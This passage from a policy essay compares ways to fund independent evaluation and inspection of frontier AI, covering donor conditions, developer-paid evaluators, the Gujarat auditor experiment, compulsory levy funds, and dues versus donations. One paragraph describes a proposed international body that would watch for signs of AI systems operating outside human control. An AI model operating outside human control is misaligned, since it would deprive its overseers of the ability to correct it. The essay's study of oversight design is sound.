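A government that funds an AI body may also want its own companies to succeed. It could stop giving after an unfavourable report, or earmark its money for examining a rival country's companies. Curl recommends governing such gifts by rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for international organisations in general. Each project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should provide more than a set share of a programme, and the organisation should decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. An AI body could use such rules to reject any condition about which companies or countries it examines. But the rules would not stop a donor from leaving, or a director from softening a report for fear of losing one.

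The conflict is more direct when a company pays its own examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI, because developers mostly choose their evaluators and often pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access much like that of employees. Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluations, so it still chose its own examiner.

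There is experimental evidence that changing who pays can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For half the plants in the experiment, auditors were assigned at random and received a flat fee from a central pool, and an independent agency repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

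This is the best evidence in favour of a common pool, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the central payment contributed. Smoke is also easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney, whereas AI evaluators are still working out how to measure some dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, and through an industry levy. It finds little evidence on which works best and recommends none of them.

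AI companies could voluntarily pool money for independent assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that they pay into a common fund, possibly in proportion to their investments in general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start it. According to the plan, philanthropic money is too unpredictable and too small to pay for the assessments alone. A common fund would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient examiner, but any company could still leave after a bad result. The fund would then have the same weakness as the Nuclear Security Fund, whose government donors can also stop paying.

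Kalkar and colleagues would require companies by law to pay into a fund. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, then choose and pay the evaluator for each case. A company could object to an evaluator as conflicted or unqualified, but could not pick its own. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The plan borrows from the U.S. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees companies' auditors and charges companies compulsory fees. Kalkar and the three colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and independent evaluators would gain from such a fund, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

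The plan would be harder to carry out internationally. An international body can't compel a company to pay, so national governments would have to pass the laws and probably collect the money. Most of it would then come through the few governments that host the largest companies, which could withhold it as easily as their dues. Fees for individual inspections would cover only a small part of an inspection body's costs. Curl estimates that about 45 companies paying $200,000 each could provide roughly $10 million a year. The exact product is $9 million, or 2 to 18 per cent of the body's estimated cost.

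Even with independent funding, an evaluator would still depend on companies for access to future models, which they now grant voluntarily. An evaluator that receives no money from a company may still avoid a harsh conclusion for fear of losing that access. IAEA inspectors don't have to rely on goodwill when a safeguards agreement obliges a state to admit them.

### Donations first, dues from the start, or no common fund

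Supporters of starting with donations argue that a treaty would take too long. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international body to look for signs of AI systems operating outside human control. It would study sources such as AI conversations that users publish and public records of internet infrastructure. They think philanthropists could pay for it now, and much of the work would not need AI companies' consent. IDAIS also recommends beginning with a coordinating body and moving to stronger global governance later.

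This argument is good for research, training and monitoring public sources. It is weaker for inspections, which need legal access as well as money, so donors could not make them start much sooner. The Nuclear Security Fund began as an emergency measure, which shows that a temporary arrangement can last. An AI body could set a date after which donations may no longer pay for its core work. That would put pressure on members to agree on dues, but if they failed, the body could be forced to close. Members might not need a new treaty to start paying, since the OECD's AI partnership charges its members a fee under the rules of an existing organisation.

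Those who insist on dues argue that an examiner must not depend on the goodwill of those it examines. Curl thinks an AI body's decisions are very likely to upset its members, because the United States or China will object to anything that seems to favour the other. The body should therefore be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions. This argument is persuasive for inspections, but the late payments at the IAEA since 2025 show that large payers can also put pressure on a body that relies on dues.

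The scale of dues could make this problem worse. Curl wants members to pay in proportion to what they gain, as at the International Maritime Organization, where dues depend on the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet. If an AI body based its dues on the size of each country's AI industry, the United States and China together would probably owe well over 45 per cent of the total. This would be fairer in one sense, but the body would depend even more on two governments. Members could cap the largest shares, but everyone else would then pay more.

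Penalising non-payers is also difficult. Curl suggests that the body could suspend a non-payer's access to its reports, computing resources or model evaluations. Losing these services might matter more to a government than losing a vote. But suspending inspections would be a mistake, because a government could then protect its companies from scrutiny by not paying.

A third group would avoid a common fund and rely on national institutes, so that no single withdrawal could leave the others without money. But spending would then depend on each government's enthusiasm. In 2024 Curl put the British institute's budget at about $132 million and the American institute's at $10 million, though the two figures may cover different periods. Countries that already cooperate can work this way, but the network of institutes has no formal procedures for coordinating those that don't.

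National institutes also have a conflict of interest, because a government that examines its own companies may want them to beat foreign competitors. Foreign institutes could provide a check, but laws often hinder them. China requires companies to store important data in the country and to get approval before sending it abroad, and American export controls restrict foreign access to some AI technology. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported no known outside testing of Chinese systems before their release. An international body would face the same laws, whoever paid for it, unless its members agreed to change them.
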